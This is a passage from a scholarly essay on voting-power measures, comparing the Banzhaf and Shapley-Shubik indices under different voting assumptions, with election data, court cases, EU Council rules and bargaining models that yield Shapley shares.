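The two assumptions can therefore imply very different probabilities that a large voter decides the outcome. Suppose that one shareholder has 40% of the votes in a company, thousands of small shareholders have the rest, and a motion needs a majority. If the small shareholders each vote yes independently with probability 1/2, their votes split almost exactly 30% to 30%, and the large shareholder decides nearly every motion. Under homogeneity, a fraction p of the small shareholders votes yes, where p is uniform between 0 and 1. The large shareholder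 decides only if their yes votes make up between 10% and 50% of the total, so p must lie between 1/6 and 5/6, which has probability 2/3.

Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, finds a similar gap for Conder Group, a London-listed company whose largest shareholder had 35% of the votes. That shareholder scores 0.92 on the normalised Banzhaf index and 0.51 on the Shapley-Shubik index. The second largest shareholder, with 12.5% of the votes, scores 0.003 on Banzhaf and 0.089 on Shapley-Shubik. At another company, Aurora, where every shareholder had less than 3% of the votes, the two indices nearly agree.

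### Other patterns, other measures

We can also use voting patterns other than these two. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that to measure how often a voter is decisive, we need both the voting rule and a probability for every combination of votes. We can then add up the probabilities of the combinations in which the voter is decisive.

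Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, had reached a similar result from axioms. He requires a measure of one player's power to run from 0 to 1, give a null player 0 and a dictator 1, and depend additively on the winning and losing groups. Any such measure is an average of the player's marginal contributions, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Weber calls these measures probabilistic values and interprets the weights as the player's beliefs about which group will invite him to join. Two players may have quite different beliefs.

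If we also require that the measure not depend on the players' names and that it work for any number of players, only the measures that Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) call semivalues in *Value theory without efficiency* remain. These satisfy Shapley's axioms except perhaps efficiency. Each semivalue corresponds to one distribution of the shared probability p. If p is always 1/2, we get the Banzhaf measure, and if p is uniform between 0 and 1, we get the Shapley value.

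Weber proves that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose numbers always sum to 1, and uses this to argue against the Banzhaf measure. He imagines a coalition growing one member at a time. Exactly one member turns it from losing to winning, so if the members agree about how the coalition grows, their probabilities of being that member must sum to 1. The Banzhaf measures of A, B and C sum to 5/4. On Weber's account, each member believes he is especially likely to join near the middle, which can't be true of every member.

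This is a good objection to using the Banzhaf measure for coalitions that grow one member at a time, but it doesn't apply to a vote, where two members can be decisive at once. A, B and C can therefore agree completely about how everyone votes and still have probabilities of being decisive that sum to 5/4.

In Weber's most striking example, three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, a great many tiny voters share 10, and a motion needs 55. The normalised Banzhaf measures of all three large voters are close to 0. If the largest gives a minute fraction of its votes to the tiny ones, all three measures rise to about 1/3. The largest voter appears to gain power by giving votes away only because of the rescaling, as in the bloc paradox. Its unnormalised measure falls from about 5/8 to 1/2.

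### When B copies A

Now suppose that B always votes as A does, C votes independently of them, and A and C each support half of all motions. C is never decisive, because A and B never disagree. B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no, which happens a quarter of the time. A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, so A's probability of being decisive is 3/4. A and B are each as likely to be decisive as they would be if all three voted independently, even though B's vote is not independent of A's.

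The motion passes exactly when A votes yes, so A and B always succeed, meaning they are on the winning side, and C succeeds half the time. Penrose's relation for random voting puts the probability of success at one half plus half the probability of being decisive, which would give B only 5/8. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. The probability of success always equals the probability of being decisive plus the probability of luck, which means being on the winning side without being decisive. For B, these are 1/4 and 3/4.

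Whether B has any influence depends on whether it is free to stop copying A, which the voting record can't show. If B is free to stop, its influence is real, because it could defeat a quarter of motions by breaking away. If A holds B's proxy and casts both votes, B can't defeat any motion, and we should treat A as one voter with 99 votes.

A's 3/4 is also questionable. When all three vote no, A is not decisive, because a single yes would not pass the motion. But if B copies A, then B would have voted yes if A had, and the motion would have passed. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) deliberately excludes this kind of effect by defining voting power as the effect of changing one vote while all the others stay the same.

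Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, explains why independence makes that definition a sensible measure of influence. If A votes independently of B and C, A's probability of being decisive equals the rate at which the motion's chance of passing rises with A's probability of voting yes. When all three vote independently with probability 1/2, raising A's probability of voting yes by 10 percentage points raises the motion's chance by 7.5 points. If B copies A, the motion's chance rises by the full 10 points. A's influence is then 1 by this standard, although A's probability of being decisive is still 3/4.

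In Machover's own, more extreme example, five people vote by majority, and all combinations of votes are equally likely except three-to-two splits, which never happen. One person's switch can't reverse a four-to-one vote, so nobody is ever decisive, but Machover calls it absurd to conclude that nobody has any influence. He also rejects measuring influence by success, or how often a voter is on the winning side, because a voter with no power under the rules who happens to share a dictator's opinions succeeds as often as the dictator.

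In *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, Beisbart (2007) replies by looking at groups. In Machover's example, each pair of voters could have reversed the result in half of the cases by voting differently. Beisbart accepts that the individuals have no power in the ordinary sense, but says they have power "of rank 2", since each can sometimes change the outcome with one other person's help. This can help a voter work out how many colleagues to persuade, but it doesn't show whether the voter could persuade them.

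That requires knowing why the votes match. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, ask how much more likely the opposite result would have been if a member had voted the other way. They let the member's followers change their votes too, but keep everyone else's votes as they were. Their method gives different answers for three explanations of the same votes in the committee of A, B and C.

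| Why A and B always agree | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A copies B | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| They share an ideology, and neither copies the other | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The numbers equal the members' probabilities of being decisive only under the last explanation. In Bovens and Beisbart's example, Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg decide cases by majority, and Thomas votes with Scalia 90% of the time. If Thomas follows Scalia, Scalia's influence is 0.9 and Thomas's is 0.5. If the two agree because they think alike, both have 0.5. Ginsburg has 0.1 in either case, since her vote matters only when the other two disagree. When everyone votes independently with probability 1/2, the measure reduces to Banzhaf's.

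Bovens and Beisbart also apply their method to Machover's five voters. If each voter influences all those who come later, the values are about 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The fourth is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how people would react to a split that never occurs. But this is only one of many explanations that fit the same votes. To choose among them, Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or changing one person's vote experimentally to see who follows.

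They consider the objection that voting theorists want to measure only the influence that comes from the decision rule. They reply that in practice this influence is entangled with people's influence on one another. That is a good reply if we want to know who actually determined a decision, but it is less helpful to someone writing rules for a committee whose members are still unknown, because nobody can yet tell who will follow whom.

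### Reasons for choosing either model

The usual argument for assuming that each voter independently votes yes with probability 1/2 is that we have no reason to expect one combination of votes more than another. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, says that equal probabilities represent complete a priori ignorance of the voters' preferences. Machover speaks of a veil of ignorance that hides any information about the voters and the bills.

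But ignorance alone doesn't determine which possibilities we should treat as equally likely. We could instead express our ignorance by treating every number of yes votes as equally likely, and every group of a given size as equally likely to be the yes voters. As Napel notes, assumptions of this kind also lead to the Shapley-Shubik index. Suppose nine of ten voters have voted yes and the tenth has yet to vote. Under independence, the probability that the tenth votes yes is still 1/2. Under homogeneity it is 10/11, because nine yes votes are good evidence that the motion is popular.

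For any given motion, Straffin's voters all have the same probability of voting yes, so they disagree only by chance, never because one is a socialist and the other a conservative. Felsenthal and Machover call these voters clones, which is a little strong, since two of them disagree a third of the time. Even so, a shared probability is a substantial assumption about people. Independence is also a substantial assumption, but at least it doesn't favour any alliance.

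Penrose gave a more practical defence of random voting. He admitted that it "does not correspond closely with the facts as usually understood", but said that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions, so voting is more random than it seems to the voter. That is a reason to treat each representative's vote as uncertain, but not to treat the votes as independent. I may have no idea how two party colleagues will vote next year and still be confident that they will vote the same way.

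A better defence of the Shapley-Shubik index replaces the yes-or-no vote with a choice along a scale, such as a tax rate. Napel considers voters who each prefer rates closer to their own ideal. Suppose a chair has two votes, three other ministers have one each, and a rate needs three votes to pass. If we line up the ministers by their ideal rates and add up their votes in that order, the only rate that no other can beat is the ideal of the minister who brings the total to three or more. If all orders are equally likely, the chair has a 1/2 chance of being that minister, by coming second or third in line, and each of the others has a 1/6 chance. These chances equal the ministers' Shapley-Shubik indices, so here the index measures a minister's chance of getting exactly the policy they want.

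This assumes that every minister is equally likely to want the highest rate, though not that everyone is equally likely to vote yes on a given motion. The assumption fails if a minister with one vote always wants the highest rate, and that minister will never get it.

Haimanko doubts the more familiar story in which members join the yes side in a random order until everyone has joined. Voting may be secret or simultaneous, some members may never support the proposal, and members who can see the order will try to take the pivotal place in it. He looks instead to an axiom under which, if no member has a veto, a member's Shapley-Shubik index equals the average of the indices that member would have if each member in turn became inactive.

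For three people voting by majority, each person's index is 1/3. If one becomes inactive, the other two must agree, so the indices become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which still average 1/3. The Banzhaf measure fails Haimanko's condition because its average falls from 1/2 to 1/3. That fall seems right for a measure of influence, since the inactive person loses all influence while each of the other two is still decisive half the time. Haimanko's condition requires those two to gain what the third has lost, which is hard to accept unless we already think of power as a fixed total.

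### What both models leave out

Real voters often form factions, whose members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Neither homogeneity nor independence allows for this, because both make every pair of voters equally likely to agree. Under independence, each pair agrees half the time. Straffin also proposed a compromise in which each faction has its own shared probability of voting yes. If A and B share one probability and C has another, A and B are decisive 3/4 and 1/4 of the time, as under independence, but C's chance of being decisive drops from 1/4 to 1/6.

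Factions can go further and agree to vote as a bloc. Suppose nine people decide by majority, and each independently votes yes or no with equal probability. Each is decisive 27% of the time. If three of them agree to vote together for whatever most of them prefer, each of the three becomes decisive 39% of the time and each of the other six only 16%. The average across all nine falls to 23%. Gelman and colleagues report that under random voting no system of blocs gives a higher average than simple majority rule. We can calculate these figures from independent preferences, but only if we know that the bloc exists.

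Felsenthal and Machover note that permanent members of the UN Security Council often abstain, and that no model with only yes and no votes can represent this. A resolution needs nine yes votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting no, but it can still pass if one of them abstains. Napel gives a standard representation with 7 votes for each permanent member, 1 for each of the others, and 39 needed to pass. Under these weights, a resolution passes only if every permanent member votes yes.

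Both models also take the motions as given. Suppose that a chair, who is not one of the three members, puts forward only motions that each member is more likely than not to support, so that p is uniform between 1/2 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. A's probability of being decisive rises from 2/3 to 11/12, while B's and C's stay at 1/6. The members' seats and votes haven't changed. The chair greatly influences what the committee does, but neither index includes the chair because the chair has no vote.

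Finally, members can trade votes. Suppose that A wants a bridge, which B and C mildly oppose, and B wants a school, which A and C mildly oppose. If everyone votes on the merits, both motions fail. If A and B agree to support each other's projects, both pass, and C loses two votes it would otherwise have won. A calculation that treats each motion separately can't capture this bargain, because B's vote on the bridge depends on A's vote on the school.

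## What real votes show, and the defence of measures that ignore them

The Banzhaf measure equals a voter's chance of being decisive only if people vote at random, which nobody thinks they do. But it can be wrong about every election and still rank voters correctly by influence, as long as it is wrong about all the voters to the same degree. Election records let us check whether the error is the same for all of them.

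### Are large elections closer?

In a US presidential election, almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. One citizen's vote decides the presidency only if it decides the state and the state decides the election. Under random voting, a state's chance of deciding the election is proportional to its electoral votes, to within 10%. How citizens of different states compare therefore depends mostly on their chances of deciding their own states.

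Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, write the chance that one vote decides a state as p(0.5)/n, where n is the number of voters in the state and p(0.5) is the probability density of a candidate's vote share at exactly one half. This density is high when near-ties are common. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the vote share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Vote shares therefore cluster closer to one half as n grows, so p(0.5) grows in proportion to √n and the chance of deciding the state is about 0.8/√n.

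With a million voters, that is about one chance in 1,250, and the candidates would typically finish about a tenth of a percentage point apart. Real elections of that size are rarely so close. Suppose forecasters expect one candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points. Then p(0.5) is about 10.6, and a voter's chance of deciding the state is about one in 94,000.

The model would still compare voters correctly if it exaggerated everyone's chances by the same factor. That requires real margins to shrink with electorate size at the same rate as in the model. A state with nine times as many voters as another should have margins a third as wide.

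In their 2002 paper, Gelman and colleagues checked this against the presidential results in every state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. Random voting implies a power of −0.5, and a power of 0 would mean that margins do not depend on size. The best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03. Large states therefore have slightly closer elections, but a ninefold increase in voters narrows the margin by about 30%, whereas random voting implies 67%.

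Gelman and colleagues found much the same in elections to state legislatures, both houses of the US Congress and national parliaments in Europe. The data for the House of Representatives go back to 1896. In every case the best-fitting power was nearer to 0 than to −0.5, and they suggest −0.1 as a rough summary.

Margins stay wide because voters shift together. A recession or a scandal can reduce a party's vote everywhere at once, and swings that reach every part of a state don't cancel out. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If California were 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, because most of the local swings would cancel out.

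To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues removed the swings from the data. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted each year's results so that the two parties tied nationally, and then shuffled the districts among the states at random. "Alabama in 1960", for example, became nine districts from anywhere in the country. In these artificial states the best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly what random voting implies. The square-root pattern can therefore arise even if individual citizens don't vote at random, as long as the districts within a state are independent of one another, which real districts are not.

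A state's average margin is an indirect guide to how often it nearly ties. In 1998, Gelman, King and Boscardin had more directly estimated the chance that a single vote in each state would decide the presidency, using information available two months before each election from 1952 to 1992. This chance hardly varied with the size of the state, though it was slightly higher in the very smallest states.

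### What this does to the square-root rule

Penrose wanted nations in a world assembly to have votes proportional to the square root of their populations. The next table shows his rule for two states, one with nine times as many voters as the other. Each entry is the power of a voter in the large state divided by the power of a voter in the small one, assuming a state's chance of being decisive is proportional to its votes in the assembly.

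| How margins change with the number of voters, n | Votes proportional to population | Votes proportional to its square root |
|---|---|---|
| As n to the power −0.5 (random voting) | 3 | 1 |
| As n to the power −0.16 (presidential elections) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Not at all | 1 | 0.3 |

Penrose would be right if elections followed the first row. With the exponent that fits presidential elections, his rule would give citizens of the large state half the influence of citizens of the small one. Votes in proportion to population would favour the large state by about 40%. Gelman and colleagues call proportional votes "basically fair". That is generous on these figures, but reasonable if the true exponent is closer to −0.1. The exactly fair rule would then allocate votes in proportion to population to the power 0.9. They hesitate to recommend this rule because the proportional one is nearly the same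 and easier to explain.

The result also undermines Banzhaf's claim that the Electoral College gives citizens of large states too much power. Every state gets two electoral votes on top of those based on its population, which favours small states, but under random voting the square-root effect outweighs this. When the largest state had 54 electoral votes and the smallest had 3, their seats in the House of Representatives were in the ratio of 52 to 1. If their electorates were in the same ratio, random voting would make a citizen of the largest state two and a half times as powerful as a citizen of the smallest. If margins followed the power of −0.16 instead, the citizen of the smallest state would be about one and a half times as powerful.

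Neither figure is a voter's actual chance of deciding a particular election. If a national election is close enough for Utah's electoral votes to matter, Utah will almost certainly have voted heavily Republican, so a Utah voter has very little chance of deciding the election. In 2000, a vote in New Mexico, which was nearly tied, was far more likely to be decisive than one in Massachusetts. To equalise these chances, we would have to take electoral votes from New Mexico, give more to Massachusetts, and adjust both again whenever opinion changed. Gelman and colleagues instead want a general rule that fits the general pattern.

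These studies count against the Banzhaf measure as a description of citizens' influence. They do not test the Shapley-Shubik index as a forecast of how bargainers will share a prize, since citizens in these elections are not bargaining over one. They also do not show that the index measures influence. Straffin's homogeneity assumption, which makes the index a probability of being decisive, implies that the closeness of an election does not depend on the size of the electorate. That is nearer to the truth than the square-root relationship, but the assumption also implies that a candidate is as likely to get 10% of a state's vote as 50%.

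### Judges, shareholders and ministers

When a few people vote together hundreds of times, we can see which coalitions they actually form. *The Most Dangerous Justice* (1996), by Paul Edelman and Jim Chen, adapts the Banzhaf measure to count only coalitions that US Supreme Court justices had formed, or that could be inferred from the overlaps between those coalitions. A justice who joins many different majorities scores higher than one who always votes with the same four colleagues, though all nine have equal votes. This takes alliances into account, but it cannot separate leaders from followers, because a justice who simply joined whichever side was winning would also belong to many different majorities.

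The Banzhaf measure does better with shareholders. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) cites a comparison by Dennis Leech of companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. For the large shareholders, the normalised Banzhaf measure matched experts' judgements of their real power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. Thousands of small shareholders who never meet may well vote almost independently, so this case favours the measure. The comparison also relies on experts' beliefs, which may be wrong about who actually decided the companies' votes.

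The Council of the European Union, in which ministers vote on behalf of their governments, is harder to study, even though plenty of data exist. *Mostly Sunny* (Kurz, Maaser and colleagues, 2014) mentions a collection of almost 70,000 votes by member states on more than 3,000 proposals. But ministers usually negotiate until nearly all can agree, so most recorded votes have few opponents or none. When everyone votes yes, nobody is decisive unless the rule requires unanimity. A government may have had great influence months earlier, when the others dropped a clause to win its support, but the voting record will not show this.

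### Two rulings on the Banzhaf measure

Long before Gelman and colleagues tested Banzhaf's calculations, American judges had to decide whether those calculations described voters' power. In Whitcomb v. Chavis (1971), residents of Indiana challenged a law under which the whole of Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, elected fifteen members of the state's lower house together. By the square-root rule, a voter there has about a quarter of the chance of deciding the election that a voter has in a single-member district with a fifteenth of the population. But the county's election fills fifteen seats instead of one, so its voters each have nearly four times as much power. The Supreme Court did not dispute the mathematics, but it called the argument theoretical because the calculation left out party, race, past voting and anything else that might affect voters' actual power. It declined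 to strike down the district on that basis.

In Board of Estimate v. Morris (1989), New York City used Banzhaf's method to defend its Board of Estimate. Each of the five boroughs had one vote on the board, although Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island. The city argued that the inequality in influence was much smaller than the difference in population, since by the square-root rule a Staten Islander had only about two and a half times as much influence over their borough's vote as a Brooklyn resident had over theirs. The Court rejected this argument too, finding that the calculation did not reflect how the board worked in practice, and held the board's structure unconstitutional.

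The Court preferred to test whether districts have equal populations. This test also leaves out party, race and voting habits. The Court admitted that the test does not examine whether districts have equal power over legislation, which it said would be a difficult and ever-changing task. The judges had therefore chosen one abstract standard over another. The election data justify their choice better than realism does, because representation in proportion to population comes closer to giving citizens equal chances of being decisive.

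### Power without preferences or proposals

Political scientists disputed the same issue for the European Union. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, give two reasons for not using power indices there. They argue that the indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argue that even sophisticated indices cannot represent the EU's lawmaking procedures, above all the right to set the agenda.

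An example shows why the right to make proposals matters. Three ministers with one vote each want tax rates of 20%, 30% and 60%, and the current rate is 10%. If they can freely amend proposals, they will settle on 30%, because a majority prefers it to any other rate. Now suppose that only a commission, which wants 60%, can make a proposal, and the ministers must accept or reject it as it stands. The minister who wants 30% will accept anything up to 50%, since 50% is no further from 30% than the current 10% is. That minister and the one who wants 60% form a majority, so the commission can get 50%. The ministers' Banzhaf measures and Shapley-Shubik indices are the same under both procedures.

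Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that we can build very complicated decision rules by combining simple ones. For instance, we could treat the commission as a player whose consent is required. But a veto does not capture the commission's advantage. If the ministers made the proposals and the commission could only veto them, the ministers would propose 30% and the commission would accept, because it prefers 30% to 10%. The commission gets 50% only because it chooses what the others vote on, so Garrett and Tsebelis are right on this point.

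Garrett and Tsebelis are less convincing when they argue that the measures lead to absurd advice. In one calculation for the Council, the normalised Banzhaf measures of four Mediterranean governments summed to about 0.32, but the four would have only 0.25 if they voted as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would form a bloc if it reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the loss comes from normalisation, as in the bloc paradox. Before normalisation, the bloc's Banzhaf measure would be 0.355, while those of the four separate governments sum to only 0.325.

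Felsenthal and Machover agree that the measures ignore preferences, and say that they should, because people who write a constitution should not tailor it to current governments, whose policies and alliances will change. Britain and Spain, for example, might disagree strongly about fishing but agree closely about something else. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, defends treating all combinations of votes equally on the grounds that every member has a right to vote either way.

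Gelman and colleagues reply that we can treat all voters equally without counting all combinations equally. For example, we can assume that citizens of the same region tend to vote the same way. Depending on how strong that tendency is, the chance of deciding an election can be proportional to 1/√n, 1/n or anything in between.

This reply succeeds because people who design a constitution should ignore which party is popular this year, but have no reason to ignore that opinion moves in swings. Gelman and colleagues found signs of such swings in every electoral system they examined. Kurz and colleagues, who defend research on power indices, note that many studies of how to weight representatives' votes already allow for agreement within constituencies.

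Gelman and colleagues studied contests between parties, and opinion may swing differently on the fishing quotas and banking rules that the Council decides. But this objection is a claim about how people vote, so it needs its own evidence. A defender of purely a priori measures cannot raise it without accepting that such evidence is relevant.

### Is it measurement without theory?

In 2003 the economist Max Albert argued that the study of voting power makes no claims that evidence could refute. He concluded that it was a branch of probability theory and that political scientists could safely ignore it. He also rejected the principle of insufficient reason, the usual argument for treating all combinations of votes as equally likely.

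Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, reply that the theory does make predictions. The Treaty of Nice set the quota for a Council of 27 members so high that a much smaller share of possible vote combinations would pass a motion than before. They predicted that the Council would tend to get bogged down unless the quota fell considerably. The Nice rules applied until 2014, and the enlarged Council continued to pass laws. This does not quite refute the prediction, because it described only a tendency, and a lower quota might have let more through. But the record is weak support for the theory, because ministers who negotiate before they vote can pass a great deal under a rule that would block almost everything if they voted at random.

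Felsenthal and Machover defend the principle of insufficient reason by imagining twenty voters about whom we know nothing. There is only one way for all twenty to vote yes, but there are 184,756 ways for them to split ten to ten. They say it would be irrational to give both events the same odds. But the number of ways determines the odds only if each way is equally likely, which Albert disputes. Anyone who has seen the Council's voting records would put the chance of unanimity much higher than one in 1,048,576. Felsenthal and Machover could fairly answer that such a person is no longer ignorant, but then their odds describe the beliefs of someone who has never seen a vote.

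They also say that the theory is chiefly a tool for designing decision rules, and that prediction was never its main purpose. The theory does not determine which distribution of power is fair. The designers of a constitution can use it to give citizens equal a priori power, and a company can use it to give its shareholders unequal power.

The philosopher Christian List gave Albert a different answer in the forum *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (2003). He accepts that the theory has no implications that evidence could refute, but considers it a theory of measurement that can be used in other theories. He compares power indices with indices of inequality. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, predicts nothing by itself, but economists need something like it to find out whether inequality slows growth.

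That is a good reason not to ignore power indices. But while the Gini coefficient summarises people's actual incomes, the Banzhaf measure summarises a decision rule, by counting the combinations of votes in which a member would be decisive. To find out whether influence, like inequality, has further effects, we would need to know how often those combinations occur.

### How far the outcome responds

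Felsenthal and Machover want a single method that covers both a priori and actual power. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, they recommend one that Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in 1999. It scores a member by how much closer outcomes come, on average, to what that member wants than to what someone without a vote wants.

Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, object that this is a measure of success. They imagine a group of four boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote of the other three. The leader's little brother has no vote, but he often likes what the leader likes, so he gets a higher score than the boys who vote. Felsenthal and Machover prove that the score is proportional to the Banzhaf measure, but only in the special case where the members' wishes are independent and favour no outcome over another, and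 success and decisiveness therefore rise together.

In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and a motion needed twelve to pass. Since the other five members all had even numbers of votes, Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result. Napel and Widgrén note that Luxembourg was still often on the winning side because it shared the views of Belgium and the Netherlands.

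Napel and Widgrén propose measuring a member's power by how far the outcome would move if that member wanted something different. They work out the equilibrium, which is the outcome when all members pursue their aims as well as they can under the procedure, given what the others do. They then change one member's preference and work it out again. Suppose the ministers who want 20%, 30% and 60% can amend proposals freely. If the second minister comes to want 31%, the outcome moves from 30% to 31%, so that minister has a power of 1. The other two have none, because the outcome stays at 30% if either of them wants slightly more or less. To get an a priori measure, Napel and Widgrén average these results over all the preferences the members might have. With suitable assumptions about how members vote, the average equals the Banzhaf measure or the Shapley-Shubik index.

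This method can include the right to make proposals, which the older measures leave out. When the commission makes the proposal and the second minister comes to want 31%, the highest rate the minister will accept rises from 50% to 52%, and so does the outcome, which gives the minister a power of 2. But if the commission comes to want 61% instead of 60%, the outcome stays at 50%, which is still the most it can get. By this measure the commission has no power, although its right to propose raised the tax from 30% to 50%.

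A larger change gives a more sensible answer. If the commission wanted only 40%, it would propose 40% and the ministers would accept. Napel and Widgrén allow measures based on either small or large changes and leave open which is best, though the commission's case shows that the choice matters a great deal.

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler rejected the whole approach in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005). They argued that power is an ability to affect outcomes, and that what people are able to do does not depend on what they want to do. For example, a millionaire who hates sailing is still able to buy a yacht.

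This is a good objection to measures based on small changes. When the ministers can amend proposals freely, the one who wants 20% has no power by such a measure. But if that minister came to want 40%, the middle position and the outcome would both be 40%, so the minister was always able to raise the tax but didn't want to.

The objection is much weaker when applied to other people's preferences. Whether a minister can get a rate of 40% depends on what the other two will vote for, just as a millionaire's ability to buy a particular yacht depends on whether its owner will sell. A measure could therefore vary one member's wishes over their whole range while holding everyone else's fixed. It would describe what that member can do in the actual situation, and it would still need information about the others' preferences.

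### What the a priori defence gives up

In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover acknowledge that their measure does not describe all of a voter's influence. In 1995 France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each in the Council. Felsenthal and Machover write that the rule's designers could not make the four countries equally influential and did not intend to. The designers equalised only the part of each country's power that comes from the decision rule itself. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which gives people the same rights without making them equally successful.

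The a priori defence therefore concedes that the measure does not describe actual influence. Felsenthal and Machover still make one descriptive claim, that a priori power is a component of actual power, to which preferences and alliances add. But it is hard to see what this component is. In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A's Banzhaf measure is 3/4, but A settles every motion if B and C always oppose each other, and none if they both vote against everything. The behaviour of B and C could be said to add 1/4 to A's power in the first case and take away 3/4 in the second, but these figures come only from subtracting 3/4 from A's actual influence, and do not identify an influence of 3/4 that A has in both cases.

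Felsenthal and Machover give a clearer example of what the Banzhaf measure means. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a committee passes a motion and lose £1 million if it doesn't. You know the decision rule but nothing about the members, and one of them, A, offers to sell you the right to cast A's vote. If you consider all combinations of votes equally likely, the motion has a 3/8 chance of passing without the purchase and a 6/8 chance with it. Buying the vote changes your expected result from a loss of £250,000 to a gain of £500,000, so the vote is worth up to £750,000 to you, which is A's Banzhaf measure of 0.75 multiplied by £1 million.

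A better informed buyer would offer a different price. Someone who knew that B and C vote against everything would pay nothing for A's vote. Someone who knew that B and C always oppose each other, and that A was as likely to vote no as yes, would pay up to £1 million. The £750,000 price depends on what the buyer does not know, so it can change even when A's seat and colleagues stay the same.

People writing a constitution are sometimes in the first buyer's position, and then the Banzhaf measure can be a reasonable guide. Napel says the strength of the case for the square-root rule depends on how far one believes, or chooses to believe, that voters are independent and equally likely to support either side. Someone who chooses to believe this for the sake of impartiality should not promise citizens equal influence, because in elections like those Gelman and colleagues studied, the rule would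 give people in large states less influence than people in small ones.

Some a priori results hold however people vote. Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure in the Council before 1973 was zero, because its vote could not be decisive however the other five members voted. France's measure was 5/16. That would have been its actual chance of being decisive if all six governments had voted independently and been equally likely to vote yes or no, but governments building a common market had good reason not to vote that way.

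## The bargaining behaviour that would produce Shapley shares

In the glove market, where B and C each need A's right-hand glove to make a pair worth a dollar, A has a Shapley value of two thirds of a dollar. Whether A gets that much on average depends on who can make offers, what happens when someone refuses, and how far ahead the bargainers think.

### The worth of a seat at the table

Roth proved that a chance to play the game is worth exactly the Shapley value only to someone neutral towards both ordinary and strategic risk. Ordinary risk comes from chance, and a person who is neutral towards it values a coin toss for a dollar at 50 cents. Strategic risk comes from other people's choices. Suppose you and a stranger can have a dollar if you agree how to split it, and nothing otherwise. You could end up with 70 cents, 30 cents or nothing, depending on how stubborn each of you is. You are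 neutral towards strategic risk if you value your place in such a negotiation at an equal share, which is 1/2 when two people must agree and 1/3 when three must. Someone who hates haggling might sell their place in the two-person negotiation for 40 cents, while a confident negotiator might turn down 60.

These attitudes change what A's position is worth. We can build the glove market from simpler games in the same way as the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, so a person who is neutral towards ordinary risk values A's position at two seats in a two-person negotiation minus one seat in a three-person negotiation. If that person values each two-person seat at 1/2 and the three-person seat at 1/3, A's position is worth 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. If they value the three-person seat at only 1/4, A's position is worth 3/4 and B's is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which are the Banzhaf measures. These are one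 person's valuations of different positions, so they don't have to add up to a dollar.

Two positions with the same Shapley value can also carry different risks. Kargin's *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (2003) measures this risk by how much a player's marginal contribution varies with the order of joining. In one of his examples, three players all have a Shapley value of 20. The first player's contribution ranges from 0 to 42 and the third player's from 6 to 36, so a cautious person would rather be the third. But this variation matters for payoffs only if people bargain in a way that ties payoffs to marginal contributions.

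### Offers that everyone must accept

The search for bargaining rules that would produce Shapley shares is part of the Nash program, which *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) traces to a 1953 paper by John Nash. Theorists write down exact rules for bargaining, such as who speaks when and what follows each answer. They then look for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. They usually require this at every stage, even stages the players never reach, to rule out threats that nobody would want to carry out. The program succeeds for the Shapley value if the equilibrium gives the players their Shapley values.

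Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, found a procedure that does this.

1. Chance picks a proposer, with the same probability for everyone present.
2. The proposer suggests how to divide what the people present can make together.
3. The others answer in turn. If all of them accept, they carry out the division and the bargaining ends.
4. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave, with only what he or she can make alone. Whoever is still present starts again.

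In the simplest version, which Chessa and colleagues use in their experiments, a rejected proposer always leaves. We can solve it for the glove market by working backwards. Suppose C has already left. If A proposes, B knows that after a refusal A would leave and B's glove would be worthless, so B accepts an offer of nothing and A keeps the dollar. If B proposes, B keeps the dollar for the same reason. The proposer is picked at random, so A and B can each expect 50 cents on average. If A has left instead, B and C can expect nothing.

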